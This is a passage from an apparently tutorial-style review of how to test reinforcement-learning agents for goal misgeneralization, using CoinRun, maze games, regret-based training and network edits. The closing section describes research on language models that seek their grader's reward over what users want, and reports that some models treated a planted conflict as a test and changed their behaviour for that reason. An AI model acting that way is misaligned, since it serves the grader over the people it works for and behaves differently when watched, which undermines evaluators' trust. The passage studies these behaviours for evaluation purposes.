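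Armstrong and colleagues do not state how many levels the rightward mover played. If it played only 1,000, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points, and the standard agent's excess, the smallest difference, would be little more than twice that. The much larger excess of the agent with the human choice would be too large to attribute to sampling error even then. None of these standard errors include the variation between training runs, which a tester can measure only by training the agent several times.

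### Why 3.63 points do not prove coin-seeking

The standard agent clearly collected more coins than the rightward mover. But it had 200 million steps of practice at avoiding monsters and lava, and an agent that survives longer will pass more coins whether or not it is pursuing them.

Suppose the coin lies directly on the way to the end in 70% of levels (an invented figure), and neither agent ever goes out of its way to get one. The rightward mover then scores 55.5% if it survives long enough to reach the coin in 79% of those levels, and the standard agent scores 59.1% if it does so in 84% of them. A difference of 5 percentage points in survival would therefore account for the standard agent's entire lead without any coin-seeking.

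Armstrong and colleagues suggest the same explanation, adding that the standard agent may also have learned to avoid getting stuck. To check this explanation, they looked at what the agent did in individual levels. In one level, the agent jumped over the coin, reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against the wall, with the coin in plain view behind it. In the same situation, the ACE agent turned round and fetched the coin.

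Turning back is strong evidence because an agent whose only goal is to go right has no reason to do it. But a few pictures don't show how often it happened. The paper reports only the share of coins each agent collected, so the standard agent's other 40.87% of episodes could be deaths, stalls or missed coins in any proportion. Counting the episodes that ended at the right-hand wall across all 50,000 levels would have tested the explanation much more thoroughly than the examples did.

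In another of their examples, outcome counts could mislabel the failure. The coin lay at an edge with monsters behind it. The standard agent stayed on the left and never approached the monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin, ending the level before the monsters could reach the agent. Under the rules above, the standard agent got stuck, which counts as a capability failure. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to the wrong goal, because only an agent trying to reach the end has to get past the monsters. If they are right, the standard agent may have been able to reach the coin. It might then meet Shah and colleagues' requirement for goal misgeneralization, which is that the agent be capable of the intended goal. A tester who finds many stalls should therefore check whether the coin was easier to reach than the end.

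### What the ACE results do and do not compare

The ACE agents had access to the new levels before the test, though without reward, while the standard agent had no access. The 100,000 extra steps are probably too few, compared with 200 million, to improve the agent's general skill much, but the comparison would be fairer if the standard agent had also been trained on those levels, with a reward for reaching the right-hand end. Training another agent with the real reward on moved coins would have shown how close 71.70% is to the best achievable rate.

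The human choice was only one bit of information, but a valuable one, because it told the agent which of the two goals was correct. Without it, the prudent agent reached 65.42%. In the *Fortune* article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, Kahn (2023) gives the figure of 72% and describes the algorithm as testing the two guesses by itself, without mentioning the person who chose between them. In the paper, Armstrong and colleagues leave a version that makes the choice by itself to later work. Kahn also says that the standard agent was about 4% better than one that takes random actions. But the baseline chose at random only among rightward moves, which is a much stronger policy than fully random actions in a game where nearly everything lies to the right.

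Nobody can fully check the ACE figures from the paper, because it calls the algorithm proprietary and does not explain how step 3 works. Two of its authors, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, founded Aligned AI, the company that owns the algorithm, so the company had a commercial interest in a good result. Gorman told Kahn in 2023 that a patent was pending. According to EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, a profile on a University of Oxford website, ACE and two other methods have become "IP, patents, and products for the company". The figures for the standard agent and the rightward mover do not depend on ACE, and other researchers can reproduce them with public software.

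### Normalized return on levels with moved coins

With Procgen's constants of 5 and 10, an agent that collects the coin in a share *p* of levels has a normalized return of (10*p* − 5) / 5, or 2*p* − 1. For the standard agent, this is 0.18.

Cobbe and colleagues set these constants for levels with the coin at the end, so once the coin has moved, 0 no longer marks what a policy can earn without using the screen. The rightward mover, which doesn't use the screen, scored 0.11 on the levels used by Armstrong and colleagues, more than half of the standard agent's 0.18. The upper constant is also too high if some of the moved coins were out of reach.

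A tester can replace the lower constant with the baseline's own success rate *b*:

(*p* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

With *b* at 0.555, the standard agent scores 0.08, the prudent agent 0.22 and the agent with the human choice 0.36. A score of 0 now means the agent did no better than the rightward mover on these levels. The rescaled score still combines survival with coin-seeking, because the rightward mover is bad at surviving.

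### Choosing between the two baselines

The 59.13% figure does not fit well with the earlier results from Langosco and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they report that one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed that the baselines differed but found their scoring method reasonable. The two comparisons measure different things, so a tester should not compare their numbers directly.

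The rightward mover's score estimates how many coins lie in the path of any character that keeps going right. The mover takes a few lines of code, and the same score can be used for every agent tested on the same levels. But it dies before reaching some coins, and its random jumps may collect others that a better player would run underneath. A skilled agent that ignores coins could therefore score above or below it, so an agent's margin over the rightward mover can overstate or understate how much the agent pursues coins.

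Making the coin invisible changes only whether the agent can see it, while the agent's skill and habits stay the same. If the agent collects more coins when they are visible, then seeing them influenced what it did. This would have been the more direct test for the standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained. A rate of about 59% with invisible coins would have meant that none of the 3.63 points came from reacting to the coin.

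A tester should run the agent on the same levels with and without the coin visible, and compare the results level by level. The averages can be equal even if the agent approaches some coins and avoids others. Because the agent samples its actions at random, some results will differ by chance, so several attempts at each level are better than one.

Comparing scores with the coin visible and invisible can also mislead. An agent that wants the coin but cannot make the jump scores the same in both conditions, as would an agent that ignores coins, so the tester has to watch whether the agent goes toward the coin. An agent that seeks coins may behave strangely when it finds none, for example by searching back and forth until time runs out. It would then pick up fewer coins by accident than an agent that runs to the end, and the difference between the two conditions would overstate how many coins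 it had gone out of its way to get.

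## Scoring the same agent on the proxy goal

In CoinRun, the share of episodes in which an agent reaches the right-hand end without the coin is already a rough score on the proxy goal. In other games, a tester can get a similar score by writing the proxy goal as a second reward function and adding up the reward the agent would have earned from it, which is called the proxy return. The testing program keeps a separate total for each goal during the same episode, and the agent never receives the proxy reward or trains on it.

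If the agent's true return is low but its proxy return is high, it was still able to find its way around the new levels, and we know where it went instead of to the true goal.

### Three scores for one agent

Abdel Sadek and colleagues take three measurements of each agent:

1. The true return on non-distinguishing levels, where perfect pursuit of the proxy also earns the best true return. This shows whether the agent can play.
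2. The true return on distinguishing levels, where the two goals call for different behaviour.
3. The proxy return on the same distinguishing levels.

They used these scores to identify goal misgeneralization. The other rows of the table follow from what the scores measure.

| True return, non-distinguishing levels | True return, distinguishing levels | Proxy return, distinguishing levels | Likely explanation |
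|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The agent pursues the true goal |
| High | Low | High | Goal misgeneralization |
| High | Low | Low | Unresolved: the agent lost its skill on the changed levels, or it pursues a proxy that nobody scored |
| High | High | High | The agent achieves both goals, or the levels separate them poorly |
| Low | Low | Low | The agent never learned to play |
| Low | High | Low | The agent trained mainly on distinguishing levels and finds the others unfamiliar |

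An agent that always visits the corner of a maze before fetching the cheese can score high on both goals. The detour lowers its return very little, so the tester has to check the order of events to notice it. The tester should also compare the two scores episode by episode. Averages of 0.5 on both goals could come from an agent that gets the cheese in half of the mazes and goes to the corner in the other half, or from one that does both in half of the mazes and gets stuck in the rest.

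Scores for the cheese and the corner can't distinguish a mouse that bumps into walls from one that runs competently to the bottom edge of the maze, because both mice earn nothing for either goal. Scoring more candidate goals can help. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in 8-by-8 mazes. They then tested the agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24. For each pair, they recorded how often over 100 episodes the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

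If an agent reaches neither object in one pair but readily reaches objects from other pairs in the same kind of maze, it can still navigate, so lost skill probably doesn't explain the failure. If it reaches nothing in any pair, the results don't show whether it lost the skill or is pursuing a different goal.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies the comparison of two conflicting goals to language models. It makes a model believe that its grader wants one thing and its user another. Without this conflict, a model might do what the grader wants only because it infers that the user wants it too.

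### An invented example

Suppose three mice each play 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the top left corner and 1,000 with the cheese elsewhere. In the second set, the mouse can reach both the cheese and the corner, neither lies on the way to the other, and no mouse visits both in the same episode. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 on the true goal and ends the episode. The first visit to the corner earns 1 on the proxy goal. There is no discounting.

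| Invented agent | True return, cheese in corner | True return, cheese elsewhere | Proxy return, cheese elsewhere | Reached neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner-seeker | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 8% |
| Lost mouse | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 74% |
| Reference mouse | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 3% |

The corner-seeker and the lost mouse have the same true return on both sets, so only the proxy return distinguishes them. The corner-seeker missed the cheese in 800 mazes and reached the corner in 720 of those, or 90%, so incompetence can explain at most the other 80 misses.

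The reference mouse, which trained with the cheese in random places, ended up in the corner in 5% of mazes, so the lost mouse's 6% is not evidence that it was heading for the corner. The lost mouse may be unable to cope with the changed mazes, or it may be going somewhere that neither reward function rewards.

### Three proxies written as reward functions

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on 13-by-13 grids, with episodes of at most 128 steps. One of them, Cheese in the Corner, is their version of the corner maze and has the same two rewards as the invented example.

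Cheese on a Dish adds a dish to the maze. The cheese lies on the dish in non-distinguishing levels and is usually apart from it in distinguishing levels. The true goal rewards reaching the cheese, and the proxy rewards reaching the dish. Touching either one ends the episode, so an agent can't reach both when they are apart. This makes the two returns easier to interpret than in the corner maze.

A proxy reward for Keys and Chests is harder to write, because an agent has to collect some keys to achieve the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, with η between 0 and 1. If η is 0.1, an agent that collects all ten keys and opens three chests gets 9.3, while one that opens the same three chests but collects only the three keys it needs gets 3.0.

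For the experiments, they instead reported the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so a mouse that carries more than three keys has probably been collecting them for their own sake. But this measure can confuse incompetence with pursuit of the wrong goal. A mouse that picks up two keys and then gets stuck carries both for the rest of the episode, so it can have a higher proxy score than a mouse that uses each key before fetching the next. An average well above three is harder to explain by incompetence, because the mouse must have kept collecting keys.

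### What counts as a high score

A proxy return should be judged against its own maximum, which can be well below 1. When the cheese is not fixed in the corner, the generator for Cheese in the Corner treats the corner like any other square and makes it a wall in 25% of levels. In about 18% of the levels where the corner is open, walls prevent the mouse from reaching it. An agent that pursued the corner perfectly would therefore have a proxy return of about 0.75 × 0.82, or 0.62, and slightly less if it sometimes ran into the cheese on the way.

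In the other levels, a corner-seeking mouse cannot reach its goal, so its behavior may look like incompetence. A tester can leave out these levels or report the proxy return as a share of the maximum possible. Where the maximum is hard to calculate, the tester can estimate it by training a separate agent, not the one under test, on the proxy reward.

The lower end of the scale also needs a reference. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that a return below the best possible may still be beneficial, and calls an agent's performance detrimental only if it is worse than what would have happened without the agent. In the cheese mazes, the return without an agent is 0 and no agent can score lower, so the score of an agent that ignores the cheese is a more useful reference.

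### How many distinguishing levels ordinary training needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α, the share of distinguishing levels in training, from 0.00001 to 0.1, and also trained agents with α at 0 and 1 for comparison. Ordinary training here means PPO on levels drawn at random from this fixed mix, for 200 million steps in the cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests. They then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels for 512 steps, enough for at least four attempts at a level.

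In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, ordinary training produced goal misgeneralization until about 10% of the training levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent it. In CoinRun, moving 2% of the coins prevented most of the misgeneralization.

The other two scores support this interpretation. In both cheese games, the agents had a high true return on non-distinguishing levels whatever the mix of training levels. The same was true in Keys and Chests, except when every training level was distinguishing. On distinguishing levels, the proxy return was high where the true return was low and fell as the true return rose. So the agents with low true returns were still skilled enough to pursue the proxy. The evidence is weaker in Keys and Chests, because a stuck mouse can also carry keys around.

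The 10% threshold is surprisingly high given how many levels it involves. The training program drew a new batch of levels after every 128 steps in each copy of the game, so 200 million steps covered about 1.56 million levels. With α at 0.00001, the mouse in Cheese in the Corner trained on about 16 mazes from the generator that moves the cheese. With α at 1%, it trained on about 15,600 of them and still learned to go to the corner.

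The threshold also depends on how conspicuous the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's observation is a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of thing. The researchers used one grid for the cheese but six identical grids for the dish, to encourage the agent to follow the dish. With only one dish grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. The 1% figure therefore comes from one way of presenting the game and is not a general rule for how much variety training needs.

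### Mapping the return by cheese position

The maps of return for 122 cheese positions in one maze show that agents trained with few distinguishing levels collected the cheese in only some positions. Agents trained with a larger share of these levels succeeded in more positions, as did agents trained with more advanced methods, generally. Each map shows one agent from a single training run, so another run with the same settings might fail at different positions.

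The maps show only the true return. In a blind spot, the mouse may have gone to the corner or got lost on the way to the cheese. A second map, showing the proxy return for the same 122 positions, would help separate these explanations. If the mouse went to the corner whenever it ignored the cheese, its proxy return would be high in the blind spots.

Such a map takes only 62,464 steps of play. *jaxgmg*, a code library that includes all three games, runs Cheese in the Corner at about 3.2 million steps per second on a laptop with random moves. Running the agent's network would slow this down, but the measurement would still take very little time compared with training.

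### Regret

True returns on different levels are hard to compare, because some levels allow a higher return than others. Regret, the agent's shortfall from the best possible return on a level, corrects for this:

regret(π, θ) = max V_true(π′, θ) − V_true(π, θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level, and the maximum is over all policies π′. In the earlier 3-by-3 maze with the cheese in the top right square, the best return was 0.999. Going to the top left corner and staying there has a regret of 0.999. Going to the corner and then to the cheese has a regret of 0.004, and going straight to the cheese has zero regret.

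If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, the best possible return is 0, so every policy has a regret of 0. An unsolvable level like this always gives a low return but never a high regret, because regret is high only when the agent could have done better.

### Why a high training return cannot rule out a proxy

When returns run from 0 to 1, a policy that follows the proxy perfectly can come within α of the best average training return. Whether training can end with such a policy depends on ε, which is how close to that best return training is guaranteed to get. Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues applies whenever α is no larger than ε.

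In an invented game, the cheese is worth 1 and every level is solvable. An agent that follows the proxy perfectly gets the cheese in every non-distinguishing level and in none of the others.

| Share of distinguishing levels in training | Proxy follower's training return | Best training return | Proxy follower's return on distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
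| 0.1% | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |

Training that reliably gets within 0.02 of the best return cannot end with this agent when the share is 10%, but it can when the share is 1% or less.

Judging the agent by its training return has the same problem. Suppose clumsiness makes agents fail about 5% of levels, whatever their goal. Over 10,000 episodes, the standard error of the average return is about 0.0022. If 0.1% of levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, following the proxy lowers the average return by only 0.001, which is too small to detect reliably.

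The experiments with longer training are consistent with the theorem, since more training should bring an agent closer to the best average and so reduce ε. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents given ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With smaller shares of these levels, even 1.5 billion steps did not make them as robust as most regret-based methods made agents within 200 million.

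*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result, that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. It counts another goal as diverging from the training goal only if every policy that is best for that other goal does very badly on the training goal, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues require only one such policy. The stricter condition is more useful for testing, because a level that meets it will expose any agent that pursues the other goal perfectly.

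### Training against the worst case

Theorem 2 concerns a different training method, which aims to minimize the policy's highest regret across all mixes of levels. If training gets within ε of this minimum, the agent's average true return is within ε of the best possible on every mix of levels, including the one in deployment.

The policy can observe the whole level, so in principle a single policy could play every level perfectly, with no regret. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0, and a policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels. In the invented game, the proxy follower has a regret of 1 on every distinguishing level, however rare those levels are, so this kind of training would rule it out for any ε below 1.

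The proof does not use the proxy goal, so the guarantee also covers capability failures and proxies that nobody has thought of. But it applies only to levels that the training process can reach, and the reward has to be correct on the rare ones. The guarantee is also weaker when the agent sees only part of the level, because there may be no single policy that plays every level perfectly.

Practical methods approximate this with an adversary, a program that picks training levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of these methods. PLR⊥ (robust prioritized level replay) stores high-regret levels and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL also creates new levels by making small random changes to stored ones. Both methods took about twice as long as ordinary training, roughly 80 minutes instead of 40 in the cheese games.

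When 1% of levels in Cheese in the Corner were distinguishing levels, every regret-based method avoided the misgeneralization that ordinary training produced. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three games for every positive α tested. When its edits could create new distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese, it prevented misgeneralization even with α at 0.

Picking the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret failed badly. In Cheese in the Corner, for most values of α, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable. The agents never learned to play well, even on non-distinguishing levels.

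### When the regret estimate is wrong

Exact regret requires the best possible return, which a program can calculate in these small games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes this calculation as intractable in general, because the best policy for each level is usually unknown. A common substitute is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level. Subtracting the agent's current average return from that maximum gives an estimate of regret.

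This estimate failed in Keys and Chests because an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance when keys are plentiful and chests are rare. Suppose the best possible return on a level is 2.9, and an agent that hoards keys averages 1.5 and has never exceeded 1.6 (invented figures). Its true regret is 1.4, but the estimate is only 0.1, so the adversary is unlikely to choose the level. With this estimate, ACCEL generalized worse than ordinary training. A tester who uses the same estimate to search for revealing levels could miss them for the same reason.

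*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a regret estimate that uses the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future return, and does not need a past success. If the critic's prediction is high during an episode and then falls, the agent has probably missed an opportunity, and the level gets a high score. In the paper's experiments, this estimate identified difficult levels better than earlier ones did.

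Mead and colleagues set the score to 0 for any level the agent has never solved, because the critic may overestimate what is possible on an unsolvable level. This rule could cause trouble if someone used the method against goal misgeneralization, which they did not study. A mouse that runs past the cheese to the corner would solve levels where the cheese is elsewhere only by accident, and the rule would discard the ones it never solved as if they were unsolvable.

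## Finding out which proxy the agent follows

A high proxy return shows where an agent went, but several goals may lead to the same place. On a CoinRun level with a moved coin, an agent that always moves right and an agent that heads for the wall at the end both finish at the wall. They would behave differently on a level that doesn't end in a wall, so testers need to know which goal an agent follows to predict what it will do there. Researchers have investigated this by changing the levels again so that the candidate proxies require different behaviour, and by looking inside the networks.

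### A wall the agent can walk through

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall of CoinRun permeable. An agent whose goal is to be at the wall should stop there or turn back after passing through, while one that simply moves right should carry on. Their agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and carried on through it every time. An agent with a 3% chance of stopping each time would have only about a 3% chance of never stopping in 114 episodes, so stopping must be rare or absent.

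In training, the coin lay next to the wall and touching the coin ended the episode, so the agent never had to do anything after reaching the wall. An agent that had learned to approach the wall might keep moving right afterwards because training had taught it nothing else. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the goal "get to the wall" than against the goal "stay at the wall".

### The critic learned a different proxy

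Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates of future return for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

In the levels with a permeable wall, the critic's value estimate peaked when the character was just left of the wall, where the coin lies in training. The agent then walked on into places with lower estimates. So the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being next to the wall. Both use the same layers to process the picture, so the difference must arise in the separate layers that follow.

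The critic's mistake is understandable because the critic only makes predictions. The wall stood beside the coin in every training level, so it predicted reward just as well as the coin did. But a tester who had looked only at the critic would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall. Conversely, Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent might pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned to value every situation correctly.

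### What attribution maps can and cannot settle

An attribution map marks the parts of a picture that influence a network's output. Langosco and colleagues made maps for the critic by calculating how much its estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. Dangerous buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate, which made the direction of the influence hard to interpret, so the researchers considered only the size of the influence. They concluded that the wall seemed to matter more to the critic than the coin did, but that the coin might still matter somewhat. Comparing estimates with and without a coin is a more direct test, because it changes the coin itself.

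*Understanding RL Vision* describes a more elaborate version of this method, which the researchers used on a CoinRun agent that failed only about 1 in 200 levels. They applied it to a layer in the middle of the network:

1. Raise the layer's activations from zero to their actual values in small steps, and add up how much each one contributes to the critic's estimate along the way.
2. Group the activations into a few features, and label each feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. Among the features were coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.
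3. Mark where each feature raises or lowers the estimate in a given picture.

Coins usually raised the estimate and enemies usually lowered it. But every ordinary level ends with both a coin and a long wall, so their separate contributions are hard to interpret. In the article's toy example, the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. A network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both networks would make the same predictions on every training level, so training would not favor either. If the contributions stayed the same on other levels, a wall without a coin would raise the first network's estimate and lower the second's.

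The agent in the article later ran past coins when researchers moved them, even though its critic had seemed to value coins on ordinary levels. When those researchers applied the article's tools to the changed levels, the coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate. Hilton suggested several possible reasons. The tools select only the most important features, so they might have left out a coin feature with a weaker influence. The network might also recognize coins less well in unfamiliar places, or recognize them but give them less weight. The maps alone were not enough to tell which explanation was right.

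According to the article, the character is always in the centre of the picture and, on ordinary levels, the coin is always ahead of it, so the coin never appears in the left half. Once an agent has run past a moved coin, the coin is in a part of the picture where the agent never saw one in training. If the agent doesn't turn back, that could be partly because it doesn't recognize the coin. Running past a coin that was in view on the right is better evidence that the agent ignores coins.

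### Editing the network

Researchers can check what a feature does by removing it and seeing how the agent's behaviour changes. *Understanding RL Vision* edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw feature, then tested the edited agent on 10,000 levels. The agent failed 12.76% of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37% before the edit, while its other failures hardly changed. The unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels because of buzzsaws when they were made invisible. The edit therefore removed only about 40% of the benefit of seeing buzzsaws, so the network must have had other ways to detect them.

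The researchers did not make this edit for coins. A tester could remove the coin feature and run the edited agent on levels with moved coins. If the removal made no difference, that would suggest the agent was not using the feature, though the buzzsaw result shows that another feature could be serving the same function.

Inspecting a network this way may be hardest for agents trained under the usual Procgen protocol. The researchers trained CoinRun agents on different numbers of levels, and two of them judged what share of each network's features made sense. Their subjective ratings ranged from 4% to 53% for agents trained on 100 levels, and from 70% to 96% for agents trained on 100,000. Procgen's easy setting uses only 200 training levels, which is much closer to 100 than to 100,000.

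Mini and colleagues used edits to study a network that followed more than one goal. This was the maze agent that had trained with cheese in the top right 5-by-5 squares, and it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner. A layer about halfway through its network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. By looking at these grids, they found 11 channels in which high values marked the position of the cheese.

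To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the numbers in them with those from another maze. They did this in 200 mazes and checked the agent's most probable action at the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The action changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, though they also carried some other information.

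Changing a single number was often enough to redirect the agent. The layer has 32,768 activations, and when Mini and colleagues set one of them to a high value, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they calculated the probability *p* of each correct step on the direct path to a chosen square, then took the geometric mean over all *n* steps:

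(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese to the chosen square worked even better, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they had not found.

These edits help explain what the agent is doing when it ignores the cheese. Its network usually registers where the cheese is, so failing to see it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after the researchers had accounted for the number of steps. If the choice depended only on the length of the route, the straight-line distance would not have improved the prediction. The agent seems to be attracted to cheese that is close by in the picture, even if walls make the route long.

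Mini and colleagues also tried to strengthen and weaken the agent's pursuit of each goal. They recorded how the layer's activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted that change while the agent was playing. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the change a second time did not make it more likely. They could strengthen the agent's tendency to go to the corner but could not weaken it by subtraction. Subtraction therefore suppressed the true goal but not the proxy, which is the one a designer would want to remove.

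### A yellow gem or a red line

A tester can also compare two goals without examining the network's internals, by putting both in the same level and recording which one the agent goes to. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The line was placed at random, so "go to the corner" could not work as a proxy, but the agent could have been looking for either the colour or the shape. To separate the two, they then put the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line.

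The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 mazes, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The count excludes mazes where the only route to the gem ran through the red line, because reaching the line there would not show which object the agent was pursuing. In an earlier version of the experiment, the agent trained on a yellow gem and then almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem, so it followed colour over shape with different shapes as well.

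Both choices are consistent with the training reward, which was given only for objects that were both yellow and line-shaped. The result counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to pursue lines.

Low image resolution may have led the agent to follow colour rather than shape. The agent's image is 64 pixels wide and covers 25 squares across in the largest mazes, so each object is less than 3 pixels wide, which is enough to show its colour but barely enough to show its shape.

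### 276 pairs of objects

A test with one pair of objects can't show whether an agent generally prefers a colour or whether that pair is unusual. Brown and Young avoided this problem by testing 276 pairs. Their agents trained on objects in three colours and four shapes, and the tests added one new colour and two new shapes.

To summarize how often an agent reached each object or neither, the researchers used Elo scores, a system best known for ranking chess players. Each object gets a score *V*, and the predicted probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is:

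P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*V*_A − *V*_B) / 400))

Brown and Young treated "reached neither" as a third competitor and fixed its score at 0. A positive score for an object therefore means that the agent is more likely to reach it than to run out of time without reaching anything, and a negative score means the reverse.

Here is an invented agent's record for two pairs, with 100 episodes each:

| Objects in the maze | Reached the first | Reached the second | Reached neither |
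|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross and blue ring | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Blue ring and black diamond | 40 | 20 | 40 |

The agent reached the ring exactly as often as it reached nothing, so the ring's score is 0. It reached the cross three times as often as it reached nothing, so the cross's score is 400 × log₁₀(3), or 191. It reached the diamond half as often as it reached nothing, so the diamond's score is −120.

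These scores also predict what the agent will do with a pair it has not yet encountered. The cross leads the diamond by 311 points, so the agent should choose the cross 86% of the time when it reaches either one. Over 100 episodes, it should reach the cross about 67 times, the diamond 11 times and neither 22 times. If it instead reached the diamond more often than the cross, it would prefer the cross to the ring, the ring to the diamond and the diamond to the cross, and no set of scores can describe such a cycle.

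Brown and Young used such predictions to test whether their agents' choices were coherent. They divided the 276 pairs into four groups, fitted the scores to three of them and predicted which object the agent would reach more often in each pair of the fourth. They repeated this until every group had been the test group. On average, the predictions were right for 89.73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They left out near-ties, where the difference between the two objects was less than 10 percentage points, because chance results in a few episodes could decide which object was reached more often.

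That figure is high given that training had not taught the agents how to choose between two new objects. It rules out erratic behaviour in unfamiliar mazes. The average score was negative, so the agents were not just walking up to everything. But coherent choices do not require planning, since a network that always turned toward the strongest visual signal could be just as consistent. The agents-and-devices test addresses the separate question of whether behaviour counts as goal-directed at all.

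To find out which features the agents cared about, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that shared a colour or a shape. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem. This may be partly because their agents had a much more detailed picture, with 16 by 16 pixels for each square of the maze.

The agent's preference also depended on the particular colours and shapes. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses of any colour to other red objects. An agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence of any feature, probably because the maze walls were also black. So an agent that follows colour with one pair of objects may not do so with another.

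### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young also trained agents in two stages, with a different object as the goal in each. One agent learned to reach blue diamonds and then spent another 3 million steps learning to reach red crosses. It came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, which the second stage had not rewarded.

The two-stage agents showed the same pattern. Brown and Young compared agents whose first goal had a certain feature, such as the colour blue, with agents trained the same way except for that feature. Agents that had trained on the feature only in the first stage still valued it much more than agents that had never trained on it.

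If the two goals shared a feature, the first stage could also prevent the agent from fully learning the second goal. An agent trained on one kind of red object and then on red crosses came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. This is probably because an agent that already goes to red objects will find the red cross from the start of the second stage, so learning about the shape would earn it little extra reward.

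To measure how much the earlier training mattered, Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. The model gives each feature a value and simulates how training on each goal would raise or lower these values. They tested it on agents they had not used to fit it and compared it with simpler versions. The error in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones.

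| Information used by the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Both training stages in order | 0.153 |
| Both stages, ignoring their order | 0.155 |
| The last stage only | 0.207 |
| None, with equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 |

Leaving out the first stage made the predictions clearly worse. Ignoring the order made almost no difference on average, though it mattered when the two goals shared a feature. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used one kind of network, so the size of these effects may differ elsewhere.

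A tester listing possible proxies should therefore consider everything the agent has trained on. Someone who knew only about the red crosses would have had no reason to test the two-stage agent with blue diamonds.

### Forcing a language model to choose

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies a forced choice to language models. A model trained by reinforcement learning receives its reward from a grader, often a program that checks its answers. The model may learn to do what its users or developers want, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what those people want, the two goals lead to the same behaviour, just as seeking the coin and seeking the wall do when the coin is at the wall.

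A tester can't easily separate these goals by writing in the prompt that the grader wants something different. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, includes examples of models that recognized such a conflict as a test and sided with the user or developer for that reason. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed through further training:

1. Choose two ways of doing the same thing, such as two styles of writing a loop in the programming language Python.
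2. Write thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a world in which the grader rewards the first style and users prefer the second. Describe only what each party wants, so that the model cannot just copy the behaviour of an AI in the documents.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses the first style.

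The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = (rate of the first style when the grader rewards it) − (rate of the first style when users prefer it)

If the model tends to use the first style whichever grader it has, both rates rise and the difference between them stays small. A large positive difference means the model changes its style to suit the grader.

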